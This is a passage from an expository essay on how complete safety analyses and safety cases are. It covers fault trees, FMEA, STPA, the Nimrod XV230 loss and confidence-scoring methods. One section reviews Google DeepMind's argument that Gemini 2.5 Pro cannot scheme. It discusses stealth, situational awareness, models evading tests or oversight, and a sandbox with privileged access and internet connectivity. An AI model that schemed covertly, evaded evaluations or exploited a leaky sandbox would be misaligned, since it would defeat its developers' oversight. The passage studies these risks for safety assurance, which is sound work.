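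The "expected" figures come from other people's estimates, not from records of real breakdowns. This doesn't matter much, because the groups should have agreed with one another whatever the true figures were. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the disagreement: availability, ambiguity and credibility. People may not think of causes they can't see. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a bad connection in the starting system as a battery problem. Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

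These explanations suggest different remedies for a safety review. If ambiguity is the explanation, the reviewers may have thought of the missing causes but filed them under the wrong heading, so clearer headings would help. If reviewers trust the list because experts wrote it, a manager can tell them that it is a draft with known gaps. If the missing causes don't come to mind, the best remedy is probably to have reviewers write their own list before they see the team's.

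In a second study by the same researchers, people who saw a shortened fault tree judged it less likely overall that a car would fail to start. If the same is true of hazard lists, a team that leaves out half the hazards may make its system look safer to reviewers.

### Two hospital teams and one process

Students judging someone else's tree may do worse than professionals making their own. Shebl and colleagues tested FMEA on a real process, with teams from two large teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. The two teams separately examined what could go wrong when staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Of the 70 people invited, 14 took part.

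The two hospital teams described the process similarly, with the same five main steps. Each team then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Together they found 83 different failures, so each team working alone would have missed 33 that the other listed. Some of the mismatches may reflect real differences between the hospitals, or the same failure described at different levels of detail. Even so, both teams used a recognised method, and each could have offered its records as evidence that its list was complete.

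Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with incidents that staff had reported in the trust between January 2006 and January 2009. Of the 52 reports involving the two drugs, 22 met their criteria for comparison. Thirteen of those were of types that the teams had identified, and the other nine were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of the nine concerned missed doses, the most commonly reported kind of failure.

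Twenty-two reports are not many, and hospital staff don't report every incident, but under-reporting can't explain why the teams overlooked a failure that staff in their own trust had reported repeatedly. The researchers also showed the results to colleagues who had been invited to join the teams but hadn't. Only three replied, and one pointed out important omissions, including failures to check for allergies and to record the patient's weight.

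Both teams overlooked missed doses, which shows that a second team is less of a safeguard than it seems. If two teams miss different things, each can catch what the other missed, and statisticians can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many failures neither team found. A map of the process shows what staff do, so people who study it may ask how staff could do each step badly and forget that they might not do it at all. A HAZOP team would have applied the guide word "no" to "the nurse gives the dose", and ought to have thought of a missed dose at once. A different method might therefore have helped more than another team using the same one.

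Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams use sources of information beyond their own knowledge and experience. In this case, a search of the existing incident database before the meetings would have revealed the most common failure. This remedy works only for processes with a history. The designers of a new system, who most need to know what they have missed, have no such database.

### Does the choice of method matter?

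The *STPA Handbook* reports that in all of the many comparisons with older methods, STPA found every causal scenario that they found and many more, often involving software or occurring without any failure. STPA's developers wrote the handbook, so it is not a neutral source. Teikari, who reviewed FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA for use with nuclear control systems, also describes experience with STPA as very positive, but says only that it has revealed faults missed by the older methods in some systems.

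Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a case study by Leveson and colleagues, who analysed an aircraft's wheel brakes with STPA and compared the result with the recommended practice for civil aircraft. They found hazards that the recommended process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. That process includes FMEA, fault trees and several other analyses, and is about as well accepted as a process can be. If diligent use of it can still miss a whole class of hazards, then diligent use of an accepted method is weak support for the claim that everything has been found, whether or not STPA is the best method.

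A weakness of case studies like this is that people who favour a method may apply it with more care. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner therefore ran a controlled experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly divided into three groups of seven. The students used FMEA, fault trees and STPA on three systems: the train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-warning system. The researchers measured effectiveness by how many different software safety requirements the students identified.

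The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. They identified more requirements with STPA, and the differences in effectiveness between the methods were statistically significant. But STPA also took these inexperienced analysts longer, so we can't tell how they would have done with equal time. No one knew how many requirements there were to find, so even the student with the longest list may have missed most of them.

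Sulaman and colleagues, by contrast, found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results. They applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond, then compared the results with their earlier STPA analysis of the same system.

One possible explanation is that the analysts used a broad version of FMEA. It covered software as well as hardware, and the causes included errors at the interfaces between parts, timing problems and attacks by hackers. With such a wide set of questions, FMEA is closer to STPA than the textbook version is. Knowledge from the earlier analysis may also have carried over into the later one, though this is hard to check. If the first explanation is right, a reviewer learns less from the name of the method than from the list of questions the analysts asked.

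These comparisons don't measure completeness directly, because a hazard that every method misses appears on none of the lists being compared. They do show that the methods have different gaps, which is a good reason to use at least two that start from different descriptions of the system, such as a parts list and a control diagram. Several teams using the same method are more likely to overlook the same hazards.

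Language models can also be used to add to a list of failure modes. In *Can Large Language Models Assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber questioned ChatGPT about causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system, and concluded that such models may help human analysts. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar and colleagues used language models to look for defeaters in the safety arguments for two systems. They reported that the models found some known defeaters and some plausible ones that people had not foreseen. Models have improved so much since then that these results are weak evidence of how a current one would perform.

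A team can easily get suggestions from a model and judge them on their merits, but it is harder to know what to conclude when the model has nothing to add. Models learn largely from what people have written, so they may overlook the same things people do. A team could test this by removing known hazards from old lists and counting how many the model restores, though it would have to make sure the model had not already read the full lists. Even a good score would only show that the model can find the kinds of hazard people have already found.

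## Gaps found in real safety arguments

Listing every hazard is only useful if somebody deals with them. In March 2005, engineers finished a safety case for a British military aircraft. It listed the hazard that destroyed one of these aircraft 18 months later.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the RAF's Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an official review, which reported in 2009. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) summarises his findings for nuclear engineers. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in the lower fuselage after the aircraft refuelled in the air. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic fire suppression.

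Design choices and modifications from the 1960s onwards left the RAF's Nimrod aircraft with fuel close to pipes at 400 degrees. There were fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but people came to regard them as normal. From the late 1990s, the RAF used the ageing aircraft heavily over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract from *The Nimrod Review* published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to figures from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems and the project team concluded that the aircraft was safe.

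### Overlooked, or listed and wrongly closed?

The Nimrod safety case had identified the risk of fuel catching fire on a hot pipe, although Haddon-Cave wrote in his review that it "missed the key dangers". The review's summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, shows that the risk was listed as H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot-air duct. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups.

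Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the ministry's team, told the inquest that the possibility of such an explosion had been graded "improbable", Army Technology reported. The two accounts are consistent if BAE Systems handed H73 over without a verdict and the ministry's team later supplied one, though they may refer to different entries. Baber accepted that the hazard assessment contained mistakes and that, without them, it could have identified the fault. He called it a "fundamental design flaw" to have fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot air pipe.

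Overlooked, open and wrongly closed hazards each call for a different check. To find an overlooked hazard, a team needs to search again, preferably by a different method. Anyone can find an open one by reading the hazard log, even with no knowledge of aircraft. To find one that the team has wrongly closed, a reviewer has to ask what its grade is based on. In this case, a reviewer who asked the maintenance crews about fuel leaks might well have learned that "improbable" was wrong.

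The open entries would have been a reason to doubt the argument even if the aircraft had been safe. The claim that the team had dealt with all the hazards relied on a log that contradicted it, so under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules the claim was unsupported. The leaking fuel, by contrast, was a defect in the aircraft and made the top claim false.

Part of the problem may have been a true omission. Haddon-Cave says the safety case didn't address the lack of fire suppression in the compartment. This was a missing protection rather than a missing hazard, and anyone who had worked through H73 properly would probably have noticed it.

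### Why people believed the document

The safety case started from the assumption that the aircraft was safe, since it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is weak evidence about a rare combination of events. If one leak in a thousand ends in a fire, the chance of getting through 200 leaks without a fire is about 82%, so a clean record would do little to show that leaks are harmless. The record also came partly from younger aircraft that flew less demanding missions. Haddon-Cave found that safety cases for old military aircraft generally described them as designed and ignored their age.

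The people best placed to object to the Nimrod safety case worked at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based. None of them helped write it, and very few knew it existed. The ministry's team accepted the finished safety case during a PowerPoint session.

The length and presentation of a safety case can also hide an open hazard. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that auditors examined the process rather than the substance. He also repeated Kelly's warning about diagrams that contain the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to the hazard log. The argument looks finished unless the reader opens the log, which may show that the mitigation is much less certain.

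None of these faults was unique to the Nimrod. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but he recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. A new name alone seems unlikely to achieve much. Two of his other recommendations address the actual failure more directly. He wanted operators and maintainers to have a major role in writing these documents, and a single risk register for each type of aircraft.

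Forty percent of the entries in the hazard log were unfinished, and this was visible without hindsight. An investigator who knows which hazard killed people will naturally find its entry damning, though the other open hazards didn't bring XV230 down and many of them may have been minor.

### An outside review of an AI safety argument

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety argument about the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. In outline, the argument runs:

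1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Stealth here means the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness means knowing one's own circumstances and being able to use that knowledge. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute the premises or ask what the conclusion means.

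*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people who each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield developed with Rushby. Each reviewer first read the argument alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group wouldn't settle on one view too early. The reviewers then checked the logic, modelled the system, looked for routes to harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-arguments.

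The reviewers' first notes, once pooled, already contained much of what they later reported. Reviewers with more experience in AI and safety work spotted problems sooner. This suggests that a qualified reader could have found many of the gaps just by looking.

The reviewers first had difficulty working out what Google DeepMind was claiming. In the diagram of the argument, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text is narrower, mostly discussing harm through scheming and describing the model as "almost certainly incapable" of it. Phuong and colleagues don't define "severe harm", or specify whether "internal deployment" means use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers therefore defined severe harm themselves, as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands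 of casualties.

### Missing routes to harm

The reviewers identified four ways an internally deployed model could contribute to severe harm. Two require neither stealth nor situational awareness. In the first, staff might rely on AI for so much of their work that they no longer understand their own safety systems well enough to notice a fault. In the second, an employee might give a model far more access than its task requires. In one example, an engineer lets a coding assistant change how a cloud service is configured, and a colleague approves the change without seeing the risk. The service then fails during a normal variation in load, affecting customers such as hospitals and airlines.

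These routes could lead to harm even if the model were well-intentioned and the tests had measured its abilities correctly. They are good objections to the claim in the diagram, which covers severe harm of any kind, but not to the narrower claim about scheming, because nobody in these examples is deceived. Google DeepMind can therefore answer them by rewording the top claim, as the reviewers recommend, but someone still has to argue separately that the omitted risks are acceptable.

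Google DeepMind's own researchers had already listed mistakes, and harms that arise when several AI systems interact, as separate categories of risk in another 2025 paper. As with the Nimrod, the company had recorded the danger, though here it did so in a different document.

### What does severe harm require?

The first premise, that severe harm requires great stealth, depends partly on the claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If ordinary supervision stops everyone except the most skilled deceivers, then a model under similar supervision would have to be equally skilled to cause severe harm. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" as evidence. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company or taking it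 over.

Faulty software can cause large losses without anyone needing to hide anything, as two incidents show. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

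Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike counts as a counterexample. A defender could object that both incidents were accidents, while the premise is presumably about sabotage. An accident can get past controls because everyone is acting in good faith, whereas a saboteur has to find a weakness and choose to use it. But if one careless change can get past a company's controls and do billions of dollars of damage, a malicious change might too, even if the saboteur had little skill at concealment. The CrowdStrike example refutes the sentence in the diagram and weakens the claim that the sentence was probably meant to express.

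The CrowdStrike outage is a rebutting defeater for the claim about humans. It removes one reason for thinking Gemini 2.5 Pro safe, but it doesn't rebut the top claim, because a software update in 2024 doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Anyone could have found this defeater beforehand by asking whether an employee had ever caused a billion-dollar loss by accident. The outage had been international news less than a year before Phuong and colleagues published their paper.

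The comparison between AI systems and employees is another weak point. AI systems can work faster than people and produce more than anyone can review, and many copies of a model may make the same mistake at once. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged some of these differences.

### What the tests confirm

The second premise rests on tests. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show these abilities on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that matters, that the model lacks them in real use.

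One reason is that the tests were less varied than they looked. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on a single problem, and the reviewers thought there were only about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with good situational awareness would still fail any given test half the time. The chance that it fails all of eleven independent tests is 1 in 2,048, but the chance that it fails all of three is 1 in 8. If the other eight tests are near-repeats, they add very little evidence.

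A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question, such as poor use of software tools. The reviewers also worry more generally that a model could evade tests or supervision, a possibility Google DeepMind acknowledges but doesn't rule out.

Another reason, an undercutting doubt, is that the evaluators mostly tested the model by itself. In use, a model comes with instructions, memory, software tools, access rights and human supervisors. The reviewers' diagram of such a system has eleven components, and they say the tests cover one. Information missing from the model itself may be in its instructions or left over in its memory from an earlier task.

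The reviewers didn't publish numbers for the strength of the evidence because they thought the numbers would be too subjective. The two who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they said its outputs were "not directly useful".

### Doubts without figures

The reviewers checked the argument's logic and listed 20 doubts, ten of which they mark as ones Google DeepMind had already noted. They call the argument unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. Google DeepMind said that the doubts it listed were important, but that the argument would hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company considered the remaining risk acceptable, but the company didn't estimate that risk or explain why it was acceptable.

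These are residual doubts in the broad sense but not in Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter sense, because Google DeepMind didn't justify accepting them. They somewhat resemble H73, which was also listed without a proper assessment, but the company published its doubts next to its argument, where a critic could use them.

The argument may also hold only briefly. Phuong and colleagues extend it to the model's immediate successors within four months, but it relies on the absence of abilities that the company has commercial reasons to create. The reviewers point out that developers are working to improve planning and awareness of context because these make a model more useful. The reviewers therefore want the argument to specify which observations would invalidate it.

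### How much weight the review can bear

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Some of the gaps may therefore be in what the company published rather than in what it knew. It may well have a hazard log and a detailed description of its supervision that it chose not to release.

It is also unclear whether anyone used the argument to make a decision. The published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but Google DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers judged the argument by the standards for a real deployment. If it was only a research exercise, Google DeepMind could fairly answer that it didn't need a hazard log. But even a research paper should support its claim about human oversight.

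The six reviewers deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias. This is a good way to find faults but not to judge how serious they are. Some of their complaints are about departures from the notation and guidance they favour, and one reviewer helped create the method. Some had never worked on a safety case before. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field, and they don't claim that severe harm will occur.

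### When the test is not isolated

In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a safety researcher tests a model in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated. By mistake, the sandbox has an account with special privileges and an open internet connection, so the model can affect real systems. The reviewers list stealth and situational awareness as helpful here but not necessary. They consider the scenario moderately plausible without additional protection, and advise expecting human error.

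An argument based on such tests assumes that the sandbox is isolated. If it isn't, the test may do harm, and the results may come from conditions other than those in the record, which is an undermining doubt about the evidence. These problems are easy to miss because developers run the tests to gather evidence for a safety argument, usually before anyone has finished arguing that the model is safe to run. An argument limited to "internal deployment" may not cover the tests.

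Doubt about whether a test environment is isolated is fairly easy to investigate, unlike many doubts about AI. Before the model is placed in the sandbox, an engineer can check from inside it whether any outside system is reachable, and remove any real passwords. The team can then cite the results of that check as evidence that the test environment was isolated, instead of assuming it.

### Seven categories of defeater

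Reviewers might find such gaps faster if they knew what had gone wrong in earlier arguments. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tried to provide a checklist in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They searched for papers from 2004 to 2024 that contained safety arguments, and kept those that also recorded doubts about them. Many papers with partial arguments mentioned no doubts. The final set was six safety arguments from ten papers, including the team's own work on small drones. Two researchers labelled the doubts independently, then compared and merged their labels into seven categories. The examples below come from the team's drone arguments.

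| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The battery is new, so the flight will succeed |
| Contextual defeaters | The pilot miscalculates how long the mission will take |
| Evidence validity defeaters | The tests for maximum wind speed left out turbulent winds |
| Requirements defeaters | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
| Structural defeaters | The transmitter fails and there is no backup |
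| Adversarial defeaters | Somebody deliberately jams the radio |
| Uncertainty defeaters | Random turbulence stops the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

Most of the gaps in the Google DeepMind argument fit one of the categories. The comparison between models and employees may be a faulty analogy, which is one of the listed fallacies, and the narrow tests belong under evidence validity. The Nimrod's fuel couplings next to a hot pipe were a structural problem. But no category quite fits a hazard that a team lists and then fails to assess, as the Nimrod team did, because the categories describe reasons for doubt and the team had already logged one.

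The uncertainty category includes "unknown unknowns", such as an unforeseen phenomenon that makes a drone misidentify an obstacle. Like "we may have missed something", this gives a reviewer nothing specific to investigate.

Six arguments are too few to show how common each category is, and the researchers took them from published papers rather than accident investigations. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, that the literature may repeat familiar problems, and that a checklist can discourage people from thinking of new ones.

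Some of the examples are also debatable. The taxonomy gives "it has flown successfully in the last 100 flights" as a case of the gambler's fallacy, which is the belief that past results change the odds of an independent event, such as a coin being due to land heads. But a hundred good flights are some evidence that a drone is reliable, just as the Nimrod's 30 years were, and the mistake is to treat that evidence as sufficient.

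### A card for each doubt

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording a doubt in more detail than a category gives. The card has questions about what is in doubt, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team is dealing with it. It also has a version number, a date and a status. The questions are based on 16 criteria for good records, which Gohar and colleagues drew up from 46 papers and their own experience. The criteria include giving the reasons for dismissing a doubt and stating the risk that remains.

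The main example is a drone that flies out of its pilot's sight and detects other aircraft by combining radar, a camera and radio signals. The safety argument assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one. The card records that combining badly calibrated sensors can make their errors worse. In two of eight test flights, the drone took evasive action late. The proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but not every drone can do this. The card's status is therefore "Open", and some risk of missing another aircraft remains.

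The sample card is much more useful than a box reading "unless the sensors disagree". Gohar and colleagues found that several doubts in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", and a form with specific questions makes such entries harder to write. But the form can't ensure that the answers are right. The sample card labels the disputed claim differently from the paper's text. It also lists the problem as appearing in 15% of 100 missions, with no explanation of how that figure relates to the two flights out of eight.

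The researchers have tried the cards on two systems, the drone and a device that computes with DNA molecules, and have published twelve more as examples. They haven't yet studied how other people use the cards. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team omits or misclassifies serious doubts, or records many trivial ones, to make its argument look robust.

A card for H73 could have given the ministry's team the history of fuel leaks, the name of whoever chose the grade "improbable", and their reasons. But people signed off the safety case even though the hazard log already had the word "Open" in it. The ministry would also have needed a rule against accepting a safety case while a catastrophic hazard is open, or closed for reasons that the maintenance crews haven't checked.

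## Counting and combining doubts

A team that records its doubts on cards can show a regulator which ones are still open, but the regulator also has to decide how much confidence is left. The simplest measure is a count of doubts, such as the 4|6 that Goodenough and colleagues gave the keypad argument. They call this number a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon, and call their approach eliminative argumentation. Other researchers give each claim an ordinary probability and use those to calculate the probability of the top claim.

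### From Bacon to a score

*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces the idea to the scientific method that Bacon published in 1620. To investigate heat, Bacon's scientist makes one table of hot things, such as sunlight and lightning, another of similar things that aren't hot, and a third of things whose heat varies. The scientist then looks for an explanation that fits all three. Bacon had little respect for people who only listed favourable instances. He thought a general rule gained support by holding in more kinds of relevant circumstances, and that a single counterexample refuted it. He planned to set out this kind of reasoning more exactly in a later volume, but never did.

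In the 1970s, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen proposed a way to grade the support for a hypothesis. His example is Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether bees came back to it. The bees might have been returning because of smell or shape, so he varied those too.

In Cohen's scheme, each field of research has a list of factors that have proved some of its generalizations false, with the most troublesome first. Test 1 varies the first factor, test 2 varies the first two, and so on. If there are four tests and a hypothesis passes the first three but fails the last, its grade is 3|4. Repeating test 3 a hundred times might expose a mistake and lower the grade, but could never raise it to 4|4, because the repetitions don't vary the fourth factor.

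These grades are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not the distances between grades. Finishing positions in a race are also ordinal, since the winner may be a second ahead of the runner-up, who may be ten minutes ahead of everyone else.

### Eight doubts about four blocks

Goodenough and colleagues adapted the idea to safety arguments by counting defeaters instead of Cohen's tests. Their example is the program with four blocks of code, where a successful test ran blocks 1, 2 and 4. The claim is that no block contains an egregious error, meaning one that makes every run of the block fail.

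| Kind of defeater | What might be wrong | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | There is an egregious error in block 1, 2, 3 or 4 (one defeater for each) | 3 of 4 |
| Undercutting | The inference rule has exceptions | 1 of 1 |
| Undermining | The way of judging success is unsound; the results are for another version; the record of which blocks ran is wrong | 0 of 3 |

The undercutting defeater is eliminated because the rule is true by definition. The total is 4|8, meaning that the team has eliminated four of the eight doubts it identified. This can't be reduced to 1|2, which would mean that the team had identified only two doubts. A score of 0|8 would mean that the team had not yet eliminated any doubts about the claim, not that the claim was false.

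The top claim, that the *program* has no egregious errors, faces the eight doubts counted in the 4|8 score and one more, that the team overlooked a block when dividing up the program. If this doubt is open, the top claim scores 4|9. When several subclaims support a claim, Goodenough and colleagues merge their lists of doubts and count any shared doubt once. Suppose that one subclaim scores 3|4, another scores 2|3, and the rule connecting them to the claim above has one open doubt. The claim above scores 5|8 if the subclaims share no doubts, but 3|5 if all the doubts about the second subclaim also apply to the first.

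The table counts three rebutting defeaters as eliminated, which is odd because nobody has checked the test that eliminated them. In the keypad example, Goodenough and colleagues avoided this by counting only the most specific doubts. Under the same rule, the three doubts about the test would replace the errors in blocks 1, 2 and 4 in the count, and the score would be 1|5.

### The same test as a probability

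The test raises the ordinary probability that the program has no egregious errors only from 0.996 to 0.999. Goodenough and colleagues find it more illuminating that the score for the rebutting defeaters rises from 0|4 to 3|4. The two measures agree more closely than they appear to, because the probability of an error falls by three quarters, from about 0.004 to 0.001, and the test ran three quarters of the blocks.

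They agree only because the blocks are equally risky. Suppose that block 3 is new code with a one in ten chance of an egregious error, and that each of the other blocks has a one in 10,000 chance. The same test still raises the score from 0|4 to 3|4, but the probability that the program has no egregious errors rises only from 0.8997 to 0.9, because nearly all the risk is in block 3, which the test missed.

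One advantage of the count is that nobody has to invent a probability for each block. It also makes a reader much more likely to notice doubts about the evidence. If there is a 5% chance that the test was worthless, the probability in the original example falls only from 0.9990 to 0.9989, because the program was probably fine before anyone tested it. In the count, the open doubts about the test make up three of the eight.

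### How to get a better score without a safer system

New doubts can always be added, and a team can count only the ones it has identified. If a reviewer of the keypad raises a reasonable new doubt, the score falls from 4|6 to 4|7. If the team had never wondered whether its trial users and their working conditions were typical, the score would have been 4|4, which Goodenough and colleagues would call "total (Baconian) confidence". The keypad and the evidence are the same in all three cases. A perfect score therefore means only that the team has eliminated every doubt it identified, and it is easiest to get when the team looks for few doubts.

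The score also depends on how the team words its argument. The four-block program has two paths, one through block 2 and the other through block 3. The team could claim that neither path contains an egregious error, instead of making the claim about blocks. The same test would then eliminate one of two rebutting defeaters, for a score of 1|2 instead of 3|4. Either way, nobody has run block 3. Goodenough and colleagues use this example to warn against comparing scores from different arguments.

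Some useful work doesn't change the score. Suppose a doubt about reliability disappears once a system has passed 15,000 tests. Goodenough and colleagues say that passing another 15,000 wouldn't increase Baconian confidence. But if there are no failures and the tests represent real use, the extra tests halve the failure rate that the team can rule out with 99% confidence, from about 3 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. This could matter a great deal for an emergency shutdown system.

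In later work, Goodenough and colleagues advised teams to concentrate on the number of doubts still open, since those doubts are the work left to do. This is sensible advice for a team planning its next month, but the number doesn't help a regulator compare a team that has three open doubts with one that has none because it never looked for any.

### Why ranks cannot be added

Graydon, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, objects that the score in eliminative argumentation is not the one Cohen defined. Cohen's tests belong to one class of hypotheses and are ordered by importance, and each test includes the ones before it. Goodenough and colleagues dropped all three conditions, counted each defeater as one unit, and added the units together.

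Cohen had considered a simple count and rejected it, partly because one factor can matter more than several others. For example, he thought that whether a bird is mating probably matters more to a hypothesis about its plumage than the temperature does. Graydon gives an example from software testing. One doubt is that the results came from the wrong version of the software. Another is that random errors in a computer's memory corrupted the test report while somebody was typing it. A simple count gives both doubts equal weight, although the second is absurdly unlikely.

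Suppose engineers agree on a list of three doubts about test results, from most to least important: the results may be for the wrong version, the way of telling a pass from a fail may be unsound, and memory errors may have corrupted the report. Team P eliminates the first two doubts and team Q the last two. Both score 2|3 by counting. On Cohen's scheme, P has rank 2 and Q has rank 0, because Q hasn't eliminated the most important doubt. The ranks put the teams in the right order, but the steps between ranks have no fixed size, so nobody can add ranks from different lists or divide one rank by another.

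Some of the confusion may come from David Schum, who extended Cohen's method to chains of reasoning such as a witness's testimony. We may doubt whether the witness is honest, whether she believed her senses, and whether her senses were accurate. In one early work Schum added up the number of questions answered at each stage, though he repeatedly warned that the grades couldn't be combined algebraically. Graydon thinks Schum meant the totals only as an illustration.

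Goodenough and colleagues reply that developers wouldn't list trivial doubts to inflate a score, just as they wouldn't pad a safety case with trivial hazards. But even honest analysts can divide the same uncertainty differently, as the example of blocks and paths shows. Graydon accepts that most defeaters might be similar enough in importance for a count to be useful, but he knew of no study that had tested this.

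He also describes a method by Duan and colleagues that converts the score into a probability curve and treats the curve's width as uncertainty. Their formula gives a width of 0.25 for a score of 8|10. If the team splits every doubt into ten smaller ones, the score becomes 80|100 and the width falls to 0.08, even though the team has learned nothing new.

Graydon recommends that researchers give the new measure a different name, to avoid confusion with Cohen's, and tell readers that nobody has yet shown by experiment that it is valid. He has no such complaint about the separate confidence argument that Hawkins and colleagues proposed, because it doesn't produce a score.

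### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

In Assurance 2.0, confidence in a claim is the assessor's probability that it is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe two rules that they used to recommend for working upwards from subclaims. If the subclaims are independent, the assessor multiplies:

confidence in the claim ≥ c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

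If they may be related, the assessor adds up the doubts, up to a maximum of 1:

doubt in the claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The sum covers the worst case, in which no two subclaims are ever false together, so that each adds its full share of doubt.

If an argument has twenty independent subclaims, one for each hazard, and the assessor is 99% confident in each, then the assessor's confidence that all twenty are true should be 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The doubts add up to 0.20, so the sum rule gives 0.80. Either way, the assessor has nearly a one in five chance of accepting at least one false subclaim.

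The argument also needs a completeness claim. If the assessor is 90% confident in that claim, the product falls to about 0.74 and the sum rule gives 0.70. If further work raises confidence in each of the twenty subclaims to 99.9%, the product rises to 0.88. Even if all twenty were certain, the product could not exceed 0.9 without a better search for hazards.

The 0.9 limits what the argument can establish, not how likely the system is to be safe. A system may be safe even if its list of hazards is incomplete. Both rules omit this possibility, so the product rule gives only a minimum.

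Both rules share a flaw with the Baconian count. Every factor in the product is at most 1, so deleting a subclaim can never lower the result and usually raises it. If the team deletes ten of its twenty hazards, the product rises from 0.82 to 0.90. Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by having reviewers check the logic before anyone calculates. A reviewer who knew about the deleted hazards would reject the completeness claim. But if nobody had thought of those ten hazards, the argument would pass the check and get the higher figure.

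### A rule for each kind of step

By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use. They found that the results got very low towards the top of an argument and hardly depended on its structure. They now choose a rule according to how the subclaims support the claim. The table gives their results for three subclaims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
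|---|---|---|
| Unknown, and the claim needs all of them | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| Independent, and the claim needs all of them | Multiply | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, assuming at each step that the earlier subclaims are true (0.9, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate share of the concerns | Take an average weighted by share (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.865 |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest | 0.9 |
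| Each gives independent support to the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The final doubt is 0.45 under the first rule and 0.003 under the last, a difference of a factor of 150. The choice of rule may therefore deserve more of an assessor's attention than whether a subclaim should get 0.8 or 0.85.

The last rule suits a claim such as "the software contains no unreachable code" when both testing and static analysis support it. If they leave doubts of 5% and 10%, and the doubts are independent, the combined doubt is 0.5%. Independence matters most when the support is weak. For two subclaims with 49% confidence each, this rule gives 74% confidence, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, depending on how much their concerns overlap.

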